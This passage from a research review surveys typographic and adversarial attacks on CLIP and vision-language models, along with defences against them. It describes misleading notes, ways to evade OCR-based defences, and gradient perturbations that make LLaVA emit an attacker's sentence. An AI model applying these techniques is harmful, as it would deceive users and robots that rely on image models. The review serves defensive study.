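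Accuracy on photographs of real attacks rose by 41 percentage points, even though the training words were digital. Azuma and Matsui (2023) got a much smaller gain when they repeated the method in *Defense-Prefix for Preventing Typographic Attacks on CLIP*. Accuracy on the PAINT photograph set, 110 pictures of everyday objects with misleading sticky notes, rose from 50.0% to 58.2%. One likely reason is that they used a small "Base" model, since Ilharco and colleagues had found that PAINT works better on larger models. They also set α to 0.35, which keeps the weights fairly close to the originals.

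### A learned word before the class name

Azuma and Matsui's method, Defense-Prefix, leaves CLIP's weights unchanged. It adds an artificial word to the class descriptions, so that "a photo of a dog" becomes "a photo of a DP dog". Training adjusts only the single vector that represents this word.

Each training example is a pair of pictures, an ImageNet photograph and a copy with a wrong class name printed on it. The loss has two parts:

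L = L(defence) + 3 · L(identity)

The defence loss is low when CLIP, using the new descriptions, gives the right class a high probability for the attacked copy. The identity loss is low when adding the new word barely changes the class probabilities for the unaltered photograph. The identity loss is important for preserving the meaning of the class names. Average accuracy on ten ordinary test sets was 60.9% with it and 55.4% without it.

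Azuma and Matsui compared Defense-Prefix with PAINT and with Materzyńska and colleagues' linear projection, which removes spelling from the finished embedding. All results are for a "Base" model with 32-pixel patches.

| Method | Ordinary pictures (%) | Digital words added (%) | Photographs with notes (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original CLIP | 61.6 | 34.6 | 46.8 |
| Projection | 49.5 | 37.4 | 63.6 |
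| PAINT | 59.6 | 49.9 | 55.0 |
| Defense-Prefix | 60.9 | 44.2 | 64.5 |

PAINT does best on digital words, which resemble those in its training pictures, and Defense-Prefix does best on real notes. But the last column weights three photograph sets equally, though their sizes are very different. On the largest, RTA-100, the scores are much closer: 57.6% for the projection, 53.6% for PAINT and 58.0% for Defense-Prefix, up from 47.2% for the original CLIP.

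Azuma and Matsui made RTA-100, a set of 1,000 photographs of objects from 100 categories, because the existing photograph sets were small. Each object has a tag naming another category, such as a frisbee labelled "pen". They varied the lettering and the colours of the tags and ink, and photographed the objects from 10 centimetres to 2 metres away. A later paper describes the set as partly synthetic, but this contradicts Azuma and Matsui's account.

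Defense-Prefix does not change the image encoder, so the image embedding still contains the written word. Since words and objects lie largely in different directions of the embedding, the word that Defense-Prefix adds to the class descriptions probably moves them away from the directions for writing. An experiment with an image generator guided by CLIP fits this explanation. The generator often drew the words of ordinary prompts as text in the image, but when the prompts included the added word, it drew nonsense strings.

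Because the encoder is unchanged, a company that has already stored millions of image embeddings does not have to compute them again. Users can also get the original CLIP back by leaving out the new word, but they have to know beforehand whether the text in a picture matters.

Azuma and Matsui also used the same learned word, without further training, in RegionCLIP, a program that locates and names objects. Printing a wrong name on every object lowered its detection score from 65.5 to 25.0. Adding the learned word raised the score to 41.0, recovering about 40% of the loss.

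### Blocking heads or blurring the text

Dyslexify, the method of Hufe and colleagues, blocks the attention heads that copy written words into the class token. On RTA-100, it raised the accuracy of five OpenCLIP models by 12 to 17 points. On ordinary pictures, the largest loss was 1.7 points, when the "Large" model classified aircraft types.

Blocking heads also partly protected a CLIP model that classifies skin lesions. On one melanoma dataset, misleading text lowered the model's accuracy from 84.1% to 62.1%, and blocking heads restored it to 81.4%. On another dataset, HAM10k, the method recovered less than a third of the lost accuracy. Diagnosing a skin lesion rarely requires reading, so a model that ignores text makes sense for this use.

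The alteration also makes the models worse at reading. In word-recognition tests, the "Base" model's accuracy fell from 55.5% to 25.0% with a short list of possible words and from 29.2% to 11.4% with a longer one. Hufe and colleagues advise against using the altered models for anything that benefits from reading, and recommend them only where the risk of manipulation matters more.

Blurring the text, a much simpler method than blocking heads, did better in one of their tests. At a reviewer's suggestion, they ran a text detector on each picture and heavily blurred whatever text it found. On ImageNet-100 pictures with digitally added words, the five unrepaired models averaged 52.3% accuracy. Blocking heads raised this to 72.4%, and blurring raised it to 76.8%, not far below the 81.2% the same models averaged without the added words. Blurring did better than blocking heads at every model size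 and changed accuracy on ordinary pictures by at most 0.3 points.

Hufe and colleagues point out that blurring requires running the text detector on every picture, while blocking heads adds no work once the heads are chosen. They also value their method for what it reveals about the network. Those are reasonable arguments, but someone who only wants to protect an image classifier should probably try blurring first. But the comparison covers only clean digital lettering, and a detector may miss handwriting more often.

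### A comparison of three repairs

Liu and colleagues compared Defense-Prefix, Dyslexify and their own method, which blocks heads as Dyslexify does but finds them using random directions. The table shows accuracy on RTA-100 in percent, with average accuracy on ordinary ImageNet-100 pictures in the last row. Dyslexify appears twice, first with the results Liu and colleagues measured and then with those Hufe and colleagues had reported.

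| Encoder | No repair | Defense-Prefix | Dyslexify, rerun | Dyslexify, as reported | Liu and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ViT-B/16 | 56.3 | 65.6 | 67.9 | 68.3 | 68.7 |
| ViT-L/14 | 54.6 | 62.9 | 66.6 | 71.0 | 68.9 |
| ViT-H/14 | 53.4 | 63.5 | 66.1 | 68.3 | 76.2 |
| ViT-g/14 | 50.3 | 58.1 | 67.0 | 62.0 | 68.8 |
| ViT-bigG/14 | 61.0 | 67.8 | 67.5 | 72.9 | 75.7 |
| Average | 55.1 | 63.6 | 67.0 | 68.5 | 71.7 |
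| Ordinary pictures | 81.5 | 81.4 | 81.3 | 81.0 | 81.0 |

All three methods help every model and lower average accuracy on ordinary pictures by at most about half a point. Liu and colleagues' method has the highest average on RTA-100, but they ran the comparison themselves. To match their own method, they also reran Dyslexify with far fewer pictures for choosing heads than Hufe and colleagues had used. This makes the comparison fair for someone with little data but may understate what Dyslexify can do. In the originally reported figures, Dyslexify is ahead on ViT-L/14.

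The ranking also varies between photograph sets. On the roughly 180 photographs collected by Materzyńska and colleagues, Defense-Prefix scored 77.2% with ViT-L/14 and Liu and colleagues' method scored 68.3%. But Liu and colleagues' method had the highest average over the five encoders on all four sets of attacked pictures. One of these was a new set in which an image-editing model had added wrong class names in forms such as neon signs, billboards and watermarks. On that set, the average rose from 57.7% without a repair to 77.0% with their method. These results make it more likely that the lead is real, although an independent test would be better evidence.

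Even with the best method, the encoders still misclassified an average of 28% of the attacked pictures in RTA-100. The share labelled with the attack word fell from 38% to 17%, but the share given some other wrong answer rose from about 7% to 11%. So for some pictures, blocking the heads only replaced one wrong answer with another. The published data don't include results for the same photographs without writing, so it is unclear how many of the remaining errors the text causes.

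In a follow-up paper, Liu and colleagues try to avoid changing the model when there is no text to ignore. For each selected head, they measure the size φ of its contribution to the class token. From pictures without text, they calculate the usual size μ and the standard deviation σ. They then block the head only if

(φ − μ) / σ > θ

where θ is a chosen threshold. They report that this keeps the protection while costing almost no accuracy on clean pictures. But the rule responds to activity in the heads, not to what the user wants to know. A picture of a street sign would probably trigger it too, even if the user wanted to know what the sign says.

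### Replacing the words and asking again

*QuISE* (Lu, Yin and Huang, 2026) takes into account the question the model is asked. It is designed for large vision-language models, including commercial ones whose weights are private, so it changes only the picture and examines only the model's answers.

The first experiment tested which changes to a misleading word make it harmless. Two models answered 600 questions about attacked pictures, with an average accuracy of 57.1%. Changing how the word looked, for instance by slight blurring or a new font, raised accuracy to 64.6%. Changing or removing the word's meaning raised it to 86.6%, close to the 88.9% on pictures without the attack. In a second experiment, replacement words did the least harm when they were unrelated to the question.

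The full method works as follows:

1. The model lists the text in the picture, and a text-recognition program finds where it is.
2. The model picks out any text that might influence its answer to the question.
3. QuISE makes two edited copies of the picture. In each, it replaces that text with a different word that the model has judged irrelevant to both the question and the picture.
4. The model answers the question for both copies.
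5. If the two answers are valid and agree, QuISE uses that answer. Otherwise it keeps the model's answer to the original picture.

Suppose the picture shows an apple with a note saying "iPod", and QuISE changes the note to "theory" in one copy and "method" in the other. If the question is what the object is, the model should answer "apple" for both copies, and QuISE replaces the wrong answer with "apple". If the question is what the note says, the model should answer "theory" for one copy and "method" for the other. Because these answers disagree, QuISE keeps the original answer, "iPod", which is correct.

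Lu and colleagues tested QuISE on 8,558 attacked pictures with questions. Some came from SCAM, Westerhoff and colleagues' set of photographs with handwritten notes, and from digital versions of those photographs. The others came from SceneTAP, where the misleading text fits into the scene, and SELF, where a vision-language model wrote the misleading text. In the table, "errors recovered" covers questions that the model answered correctly without the attack and wrongly with it. "Answers harmed" is the share of correct answers under attack that became wrong with QuISE.

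| Model | Accuracy under attack (%) | With QuISE (%) | Errors recovered (%) | Answers harmed (%) | SELF only, with QuISE (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 46.8 | 78.0 | 73.9 | 0.8 | 63.7 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-8B | 43.8 | 73.3 | 75.0 | 0.5 | 54.2 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 33.2 | 63.4 | 70.3 | 1.1 | 39.2 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 72.7 | 85.8 | 67.9 | 0.8 | 76.7 |

QuISE corrected 67.9% to 75.0% of the errors and turned 0.5% to 1.1% of the correct answers into errors. Asking the model to first inspect the picture for suspicious text corrected at most 29% of the errors and turned up to 13% of the correct answers into errors.

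Lu and colleagues also report higher recovery for QuISE than for Defense-Prefix (39.3%) or Dyslexify (57.9%) on the same pictures. But those two methods protected CLIP encoders, while QuISE protected much larger models, so we can't tell from these figures which method would work better on the same model.

The low harm rates come only from attacked pictures, so they don't show whether QuISE preserves reading. With QuISE, Qwen2.5-VL kept about 80% of its original score on 1,000 ordinary questions that require reading. It would have kept only 40% with one edited copy and no agreement check. With three copies that all had to agree, it kept 83%, but the method corrected slightly fewer errors.

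The remaining loss probably comes from cases where both copies lead to the same wrong answer. For example, if the user asks for the brand of a camera and QuISE has replaced the name on it, the model may guess the same wrong brand from the camera's shape for both copies. QuISE turned no correct answer into a wrong one across 9,006 answers to recognition questions that didn't require reading.

### Knowing when to read

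Most of these methods reduce the influence of text even when the user needs the model to read it. A model that couldn't read at all would do well on tests that measure only resistance to misleading words. *Read or Ignore?* (Waseda, Yamabe and colleagues, 2025) therefore introduces the Read-or-Ignore Benchmark (RIO-Bench), which tests both this resistance and the ability to read.

In RIO-Bench, some questions about a picture require the model to read the text in it, and others require the model to ignore the text and look at the object. *Read or Ignore?* describes matched versions of the same scene for the two kinds of question, so the model has to work out from the question whether to use the text. Without the matching, it might learn to decide from the type of scene, for example by reading text in shop fronts but not in kitchens.

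Waseda and colleagues found no strong vision-language model or existing defence that both resisted misleading text and read well. They also used the benchmark to train a model to decide when text is relevant, and report that it resisted attacks without losing its understanding of text. The result is promising, but the training data were built on the same benchmark, so it would be useful to test the model on very different pictures.

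Liu and colleagues tried their head-blocking method on the RIO-Bench questions where the model has to ignore misleading text. The improvement was small, although they call it substantial in their abstract. Qwen3-VL-8B rose from 70.1% to 71.7%, and the best average gain among seven models was 1.7 points. InternVL3.5-14B did not improve. On clean pictures, accuracy changed by between −0.3 and +0.6 points. These results don't measure how the method affects answers that depend on reading.

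Another approach is to tell the image encoder what to look for. *Language-Instructed Vision Embeddings for Controllable and Generalizable Perception* (2026) reports that an instruction can make the encoder's embedding represent either an object or the text printed on it. Telling the encoder to ignore text also made it more resistant to a wrong class name covering the middle of the picture. The same encoder can therefore recognize objects or read text, as with Defense-Prefix, but someone has to give it the right instruction.

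### Attackers who know the defence

Security researchers normally test a defence against adaptive attacks, in which the attacker knows how the defence works and tries to get around it. The papers on Defense-Prefix, Dyslexify and QuISE and Liu and colleagues' first paper report no such test. The accuracies above therefore show only how well these defences work against attackers who don't adapt to them.

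Hufe and colleagues argue that an adaptive test of Dyslexify is not feasible, because attackers usually improve an attack by calculating how each small change to the picture affects the model's output, and swapping one word for another is not a small, continuous change. But attackers don't need this calculation. In 2021, OpenAI's researchers found some of their most effective words by trying many class names and keeping the best. Anyone with a copy of a protected model could do the same while varying the size, position and style of the writing. Hufe and colleagues also warn that attackers could use the paper's findings to design pictures that draw more attention from the text-reading heads.

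QuISE has a more obvious weak point, because it keeps the model's original answer if the text-recognition program can't locate the misleading text or any later step fails. An attacker would look for writing that the vision-language model can read but the text-recognition program can't, such as distorted or decorative lettering. Blurring depends on a text detector in the same way. Nobody has yet measured how easy such writing is to find.

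## Do chatbots and robots built on such encoders make the same mistake?

Yes, but the best chatbots make it far less often than CLIP does. In a test with handwritten notes, GPT-4o chose the object over the written word for 96.8% of the photographs, while five smaller open models chose the word for more than 40%. In a simulated home, a robot that relied on CLIP picked up the wrong object in 40 of 59 trials. It is unclear how much of a chatbot's error comes from its image encoder and how much from the language model behind it.

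### How a picture reaches the language model

A typical large vision-language model has three parts. A vision transformer, often a CLIP-type encoder, turns each patch of the picture into a vector. A small network converts these vectors into the kind that a language model uses for words. The language model then processes them together with the user's question and writes an answer.

In zero-shot classification, CLIP condenses a picture into one embedding and picks the nearest class. Liu and colleagues point out that many of the large vision-language models behind chatbots have no class token and use the vectors of all the patches instead. If a picture shows an apple with a note saying "iPod", the language model can receive information about both the fruit and the word, along with the question. The chatbot may therefore answer correctly even when CLIP would pick the wrong class.

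The error can still occur in two ways. Attention mixes information between patches inside the encoder, so the vectors for the apple may contain some of the meaning of "iPod" when they reach the language model. Alternatively, the encoder may represent both the fruit and the word correctly, but the language model may give the word too much weight. A better encoder would help in the first case but not necessarily in the second.

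### The two-choice test

Westerhoff and colleagues tested 12 large vision-language models on SCAM, their photographs of objects with misleading sticky notes. They asked each model what the picture showed and told it to reply with only the letter of one of two options, the object or the attack word. The table gives accuracy in percent. The first row shows the OpenAI encoder on its own; all the LLaVA models tested use this encoder. LLaVA is a family of open models, Gemma is from Google, and Llama is from Meta.

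| Model | No word | Handwritten word | Digital word |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI CLIP, ViT-L/14, 336-pixel images | 99.2 | 33.9 | 26.4 |
| LLaVA with Llama 3, 8 billion parameters | 98.1 | 39.5 | 44.0 |
| LLaVA 1.6, 7 billion | 97.5 | 58.4 | 61.5 |
| LLaVA 1.6, 13 billion | 98.9 | 58.0 | 55.4 |
| LLaVA 1.6, 34 billion | 99.0 | 84.9 | 85.1 |
| Gemma 3, 4 billion | 97.2 | 58.1 | 64.8 |
| Gemma 3, 12 billion | 99.1 | 52.0 | 64.8 |
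| Gemma 3, 27 billion | 97.4 | 81.7 | 83.7 |
| Llama 3.2 Vision, 90 billion | 98.9 | 71.0 | 74.7 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 99.2 | 88.1 | 87.2 |
| GPT-4o mini | 99.4 | 84.7 | 87.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 99.3 | 91.1 | 90.3 |
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 99.5 | 96.8 | 94.6 |

All four LLaVA models did better with the handwritten word than their encoder does alone, the largest by 51 points. The language model gets all its information about the picture from the encoder, so the encoder's output must still contain a good deal about the object, even when CLIP's classification would favour the word.

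Digital words misled the plain encoders more often than handwritten ones did. The chatbots were slightly more susceptible to handwriting, which misled them in 28% of the scenes on average, compared with 26% for digital text.

When the researchers added a sentence to the prompt telling the models not to let typographic attacks fool them, the models' accuracy stayed about the same.

### Does a larger language model compensate?

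Westerhoff and colleagues conclude that a larger language model can compensate for a vulnerable encoder. Their best evidence comes from LLaVA, because the encoder stays the same across versions. Accuracy under attack rose from 58.0% with 13 billion parameters to 84.9% with 34 billion. But the smaller model uses Vicuna as its language model and the larger one uses Yi, so size wasn't the only difference. Accuracy didn't improve between 7 and 13 billion parameters, and the version with Llama 3 scored 19 points lower than the slightly smaller 7-billion model.

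Size may help, but other results show that it is a poor guide to which models will resist misleading text. Gemma 3 with 12 billion parameters scored 6 points lower than the version with 4 billion, and it also did worse on two older sets of photographs, PAINT and RTA-100. Llama 3.2 with 90 billion parameters scored 14 points below LLaVA with 34 billion. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o did very well, but Westerhoff and colleagues can only presume that these models are much larger than the open ones.

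The most robust LLaVA model is also the best in its family at reading text. It scored 69.3% on TextVQA, a set of questions about text in photographs, compared with 66.9% for the 13-billion-parameter model and about 64% or 65% for two 7-billion-parameter versions. Most repairs to CLIP make it worse at reading, but this model apparently reads well and still gives misleading words less weight. Westerhoff and colleagues cite an earlier study that found the opposite relationship between reading ability and robustness, so better reading doesn't guarantee robustness.

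In a small experiment on the encoder's role, they also trained a new version of LLaVA 1.5 with 7 billion parameters, replacing OpenAI's encoder with CLIPA, a similar encoder that is much less vulnerable on its own. The table shows accuracy with the handwritten word.

| Encoder | Encoder alone (%) | Inside LLaVA 1.5 (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | 33.9 | 54.7 |
| CLIPA | 74.8 | 45.5 |

The encoder that was more resistant to misleading words produced a less accurate chatbot. This was partly because the new model was worse in general, with 89.7% accuracy on pictures without a word, compared with 97.2% for the original. But adding a misleading word also lowered both models' accuracy by about the same amount, between 42 and 44 points, so the encoder's resistance did not carry over to the chatbot at all in this experiment.

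This is evidence against the idea that chatbots simply inherit their encoder's mistakes, which Westerhoff and colleagues otherwise favour. But they used only one small language model and did not adjust the training settings for the new encoder. They also cite a contrary result, where an encoder trained to resist adversarial perturbations made LLaVA more robust to several kinds of attack, including added text.

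### Newer models and more relevant text

All the models in the two-choice test now have successors. In August 2026, Lu and colleagues published results for four somewhat newer models, measured before they applied their defence. The table shows accuracy on SCAM's handwritten notes and on SceneTAP and SELF, whose misleading text fits each picture.

| Model | SCAM, handwritten (%) | SceneTAP (%) | SELF (%) |
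| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 78.7 | 59.3 | 4.5 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 89.7 | 71.9 | 17.1 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-8B | 92.9 | 72.3 | 11.3 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 99.1 | 86.8 | 54.8 |

On the handwritten notes, these models did much better than older ones of similar size. LLaVA-OneVision-8B scored 92.9%, higher than both the 34-billion-parameter LLaVA 1.6 and Claude Sonnet 4. The comparison is rough because the two studies may have worded their questions differently. Still, it suggests that a small language model can resist a simple note if its developers train it well.

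The results on SELF are far worse, and hard questions are unlikely to be the reason. Lu and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-VL and LLaVA-OneVision on 600 questions, a third of them from SELF, and the two models averaged 88.9% without the misleading text. Even if they got everything right on the other two collections, they must have answered about two thirds of the SELF questions correctly. With the text, they scored only 17.1% and 11.3% on the full set. A model that ignores a note saying "taxi" beside a clock can therefore still fail when the text suits the picture and the question better.

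Lu and colleagues' experiment with replacement words used 1,810 pictures. The added text was either relevant or irrelevant to the question, and it either matched something in the picture or didn't. When the text was relevant, accuracy was 10 to 12 points higher if the text matched the picture than if it didn't. When the text was irrelevant, matching made little difference, and accuracy was close to that on clean pictures.

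So the language model is influenced mainly by text in a picture that could serve as an answer.

Video models make similar errors. *When Text Hijacks Vision* (Qi, Cui and colleagues, 2026) presents 6,057 video questions, some with on-screen text that contradicts the scene. In one example, a person is securing wooden beams while the text describes somebody cutting metal, and the model answers according to the text. The paper reports this pattern for questions about objects, actions, timing and positions. As in SCAM, the answer options include the one the text suggests.

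### Blocking heads inside chatbots

If the encoder causes most of the error, blocking its text-reading attention heads should help a chatbot about as much as it helps CLIP. In Liu and colleagues' test on RIO-Bench, the best gain was only 1.7 points (the table gives the full results).

| Model | Original (%) | Heads blocked (%) | Gain (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 63.0 | 63.9 | 1.0 |
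| Qwen3-VL-8B | 70.1 | 71.7 | 1.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B | 65.0 | 66.1 | 1.1 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 58.2 | 58.5 | 0.2 |
| InternVL3.5-14B | 53.1 | 53.1 | 0.0 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 44.4 | 46.1 | 1.7 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 48.2 | 49.8 | 1.5 |

Blocking heads raised accuracy far more in plain CLIP models, by 7.7 to 36.1 points depending on the encoder and the set of pictures. One explanation is that most of the chatbots' errors arise in the language model, so changing the encoder has little effect. The experiment with the replacement encoder in LLaVA supports this explanation.

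Another possible explanation is that CLIP classifies from the class token alone, whereas a chatbot's language model also receives the vectors for the patches that contain the word. Those vectors probably still represent the letters after the blocking, because other heads and layers also contribute to them.

The method was also less precise in chatbots. Without a class token to examine, Liu and colleagues chose the heads by looking at the first patch, in the picture's top left corner. They expected this patch to collect information about the whole picture, as some patches in vision transformers do. If it doesn't do so in these models, they may have blocked the wrong heads. The original scores also reflect errors unrelated to misleading text, so even a perfect repair would not bring them to 100%.

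The small gains are therefore only weak evidence about where the error arises. A more direct test would examine the patch vectors just before they reach the language model. If they still identified the object clearly in pictures that the chatbot gets wrong, the encoder could not be the main problem.

### When two texts overlap

Six more recent commercial models, including GPT-5.6, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Claude Sonnet 5, had trouble with a different kind of conflict, between two pieces of text. For *Sorry Robot, Happy Human*, İncidelen, Kashkash and colleagues (2026) made 300 pictures in which two texts of equal length lie on top of each other. Thin, sharp outlines form the letters of one text, and soft shading forms the letters of the other.

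Ten people read the same pictures for comparison. The table shows how often people and models got a whole text exactly right. The models' figures cover two prompts, one that asked for all the text and one that explained the two layers.

| Picture size and text | People (%) | Models (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 512 × 512 pixels, outlined text | 99.7 | 80.3 to 99.7 |
| 512 × 512 pixels, shaded text | 96.3 | 0 to 1.0 |
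| 64 × 64 pixels, outlined text | 0 | 0 |
| 64 × 64 pixels, shaded text | 98.7 | 93.7 to 100 |

At the larger size, people read both texts in 96% of the pictures, while the models almost never read the shaded one. Explaining the two layers led some models to give a second text more often, but most of these texts had nothing to do with the shaded words. Sometimes a model got a few letters right and filled in the rest with plausible ones.

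The models could read the shaded text at the smaller size, where the thin outlines disappear, so they can recognise the shaded letters but fail when sharper ones cover them. İncidelen and colleagues suggest that the models prioritise fine, sharp detail. The study used only one style of lettering, and people could move closer to the screen or further away, which makes overlapping texts easier to separate.

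This test shows that a chatbot can miss text that is plain to a human reader, even when the prompt says the text is there. İncidelen and colleagues mention stamps and watermarks on documents as cases where this could matter. The test measures reading, so it doesn't show whether the same models would mistake an apple labelled "iPod" for an iPod.

### A household robot that trusts CLIP

A robot may act on a mistake that could be harmless in a chatbot. *Not What You Asked For* tested this risk in Habitat, a simulator of furnished homes, using an existing robot program called HomeRobot. The robot has to find a requested object, pick it up and put it down in a given place.

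HomeRobot normally recognises objects with a detector called DETIC, which the researchers say written text doesn't mislead. They added CLIP to represent other robots that rely on it. DETIC still located the objects, and CLIP compared each one with a description of the requested object. If the cosine similarity was above 0.28, the program labelled that object as the requested one and saved the label in a three-dimensional map of the home. In scenes without stickers, the right object scored between 0.28 and 0.30, and other objects scored between 0.17 and 0.25.

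The researchers then placed a sticker with the name of the requested object where the robot would come across it before the real object. They used only the 59 trials, out of 1,199, in which the robot, without a sticker, had succeeded completely or failed only at putting the object down.

The robot picked up the wrong thing in 40 of the 59 trials (67.8%). In 37 of these it took the sticker. In the other three it took a knife that stood in front of a sticker, because the part of the picture CLIP received included the sticker too. The robot delivered the wrong item in seven of the 40 trials. In the other 33 it carried the item to the right place but failed to put it down, as it had also done without the sticker.

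CLIP made the initial error, which persisted because the robot program did not recheck the wrong label once it was in the map. Sometimes the robot explored the home for several seconds and then came back for the sticker. In the 19 unsuccessful attacks, the sticker's similarity never passed the threshold, which the researchers attribute to poor viewing angles or objects in the way.

The success rate applies to a narrow set of conditions. The 59 trials are about 5% of the total, and in 72% of all trials the robot failed to find the requested object even without an attack. The simulator also doesn't model the physics of grasping, so the robot can pick up anything close enough, whereas a real gripper might fail to lift a flat sticker off a table. The knife result is more worrying because a real robot could pick up a knife.

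*Not What You Asked For* proposes three changes to the program: confirming a label from several viewpoints before saving it, treating any object with printed text near it as suspect, and running the classifier again just before the robot grasps something. Running the classifier again may not help much, because the sticker was still in view when the robot picked up the object, and the same version of CLIP would probably repeat its mistake. Checking from several viewpoints has a similar weakness if the text is readable from all of them. Comparing CLIP's label with DETIC's might work better, because text doesn't mislead DETIC. The researchers did not test any of these measures.

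### Drones and ground vehicles

*Not What You Asked For* also summarises CHAI, a 2026 study of drones and ground vehicles controlled by large vision-language models. Misleading signs caused wrong decisions, such as landing on an unsafe roof or continuing through a crosswalk. According to this summary, the attacks succeeded up to 95.5% of the time when a drone was tracking an object, and more than 87% of the time in experiments with real robotic vehicles.

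These rates are higher than the household robot's, but the two studies are hard to compare because CHAI optimised both the wording and the appearance of its signs, while the household stickers carried only the name of an object. The errors also differ, since a sign can change a vehicle's decision by acting as a command even if the model correctly identifies everything else in the scene. CHAI therefore shows that written text can be dangerous to a vehicle, but not that the vehicle confuses objects with their written names as CLIP does.

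## What do these findings mean for adversarial robustness?

CLIP's high accuracy on sketches and other renditions does not show that it can withstand an attacker. One OpenAI encoder classified 87.9% of ImageNet-R correctly but scored 0.0% after pixel changes too small for people to see. Further training against such changes restores much of the accuracy, but it does not guarantee protection against a written word, which alters the picture far more than the changes covered in training.

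### Three kinds of change

The word "robustness" can refer to natural shifts, typographic attacks or adversarial perturbations, which differ in several ways.

| | Natural shift | Typographic attack | Adversarial perturbation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who chooses the change? | Usually nobody, since it comes from how people made or collected the pictures | The attacker | The attacker, with a program |
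| What limits it? | People must still recognise the object | The word must be readable and the object recognisable | No colour value may move by more than a small amount |
| What must the attacker know? | There is no attacker | The possible answers, or a good guess at them | Usually the weights of the model or of a similar one |
| Do people notice it? | Yes | Yes, though it may look harmless | Rarely |
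| Does it work on printed objects? | Yes, a printed cartoon is still a cartoon | Yes | Doubtful, because a camera also alters the pixel values |

### Why a note falls outside the usual limit

Researchers who study adversarial perturbations usually limit how far each colour value may move. Write x for the original picture, z for the altered one and δ = z − x for the change, with colour values between 0 and 1. The limit is

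‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

where ‖δ‖∞ is the largest change to any single value. At ε = 2/255, the attacker may alter every value in the picture, but none by more than 2 steps on the usual scale from 0 to 255. A classifier is robust at x if it gives the right answer for every z within the limit.

Ink on paper far exceeds this limit. If the paper has a brightness of 230 and the ink a brightness of 40, writing on the note changes the inked pixels by 190 steps, 95 times the limit of 2. Even one inked pixel would exceed the limit, because the limit applies to the largest change rather than the average.

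A guarantee for small pixel changes doesn't cover sticky notes, and a model with such a guarantee could still fail on every note. It could recognise an apple under every pixel change of up to 2 steps, classify the same apple as an iPod once it has a note reading "iPod", and keep giving that answer under every small change to the second picture.

Raising ε until it allows writing doesn't work either. From ε = 128/255 upwards, an attacker can turn every picture into the same plain grey, so no model could tell them apart. A limit that allows writing has to restrict the area of the change instead. *Understanding Sensitivity of Differential Attention through the Lens of Adversarial Robustness* (2025) uses such a limit in one experiment, with ε = 1.0 inside a small square and no change outside it. The square could hold a word, but it could also hold a photograph of another object, so the model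 would have to withstand much more than words.

### CLIP under small perturbations

An attacker who has CLIP's weights can calculate how a slight change to each colour value in a picture would affect its similarity to a chosen class. Projected gradient descent repeatedly moves all the values a little in the direction that increases this similarity, and cuts back any that have moved too far from the original. In *Adversarial examples for the OpenAI CLIP in its zero-shot classification regime*, a blog post written soon after the model's release, Fort reports that fewer than 100 steps were typically enough to fool CLIP. The altered pictures also matched other descriptions related to the false class, so the attack had changed more than a single label.

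In *Pixels still beat text* (March 2021), Fort pasted handwritten class names onto the pictures in CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. When the note named the right class, CLIP's accuracy rose from 87.37% to 100%, but a small perturbation to the image could still easily change the answer. A perturbation could also override a misleading note. In one example, CLIP labelled a bird with a "deer" note as a deer and then, after the perturbation, as a car.

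When Fort allowed changes only within the note, the same attack often failed. He suggests this could be because the note covers little of the picture. He also moved a perturbed note to other photographs, where CLIP went back to naming the object. The perturbation evidently depended on the rest of the picture, which is a reason to doubt that it would work on a printed object. But Fort shows only a few examples of moved notes.

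The most detailed measurements come from Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Robust CLIP*. They attacked OpenAI's ViT-L/14 with two strong versions of the procedure, using 100 steps each. At ε = 2/255, the model's accuracy fell from 74.9% to 0.0% on ImageNet, from 87.9% to 0.0% on ImageNet-R, and from 59.6% to 0.1% on ImageNet-Sketch. They judged that people can't see perturbations of this size, but might notice those at 4/255 if they looked closely.

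They also attacked the chatbot LLaVA, which uses this encoder, to make it write an exact sentence chosen by the attacker, such as "Sell your stocks", when shown an unrelated picture. They tried six target texts on 25 pictures each, and the attack succeeded all 150 times, even at 2/255. It took up to 10,000 steps per picture.

An attacker may not need access to the whole system. Schlarmann and colleagues computed perturbations at 4/255 for the vision-language model OpenFlamingo, then showed the perturbed images to LLaVA, which has the same CLIP encoder but a different language model. LLaVA's score for matching human captions fell from 115.5 on ordinary images to 25.5 on these. Anyone who knows which public encoder a commercial product uses could try the same attack.

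### Training against perturbations

Adversarial training is the standard defence. At each step, a program looks for the worst perturbation within the limit, and the training then adjusts the model to handle that altered picture. Mao, Geng and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness for Large-Scale Models*, adapted this to CLIP. Their method is called TeCoA (text-guided contrastive adversarial training). Write c(z, k) for the similarity between the altered picture z and the description of class k, and y for the right class. Training adjusts the image encoder to minimise

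max over ‖z − x‖∞ ≤ ε of −ln [ exp(c(z, y)) / Σₖ exp(c(z, k)) ]

averaged over the training pictures. The part after "of" has the form of CLIP's own training loss, with class descriptions in place of captions. Mao and colleagues report that their approach improved CLIP's accuracy under attack by over 31 points on average, across ImageNet and 15 other test sets.

That result may not extend to larger perturbations. According to *Quality Text, Robust Vision* (2025), the original TeCoA models were trained with ε = 1/255 and only two attack steps per image. *Language-Driven Anchors for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness* (2023) objects that Mao and colleagues had shown the method to work only against extremely small perturbations.

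Schlarmann and colleagues identify two further problems with TeCoA. Training uses only the descriptions of ImageNet's classes, so it can distort the embeddings of everything else. Training also relies on cosine similarity, which ignores the length of an embedding, so the length can drift. This can affect chatbots like LLaVA, which use vectors whose length matters.

Their own method, FARE (fine-tuning for adversarially robust embeddings), uses neither labels nor text. If φ is the encoder in training and φ₀ is a fixed copy of the original, it minimises

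max over ‖z − x‖∞ ≤ ε of ‖φ(z) − φ₀(x)‖²

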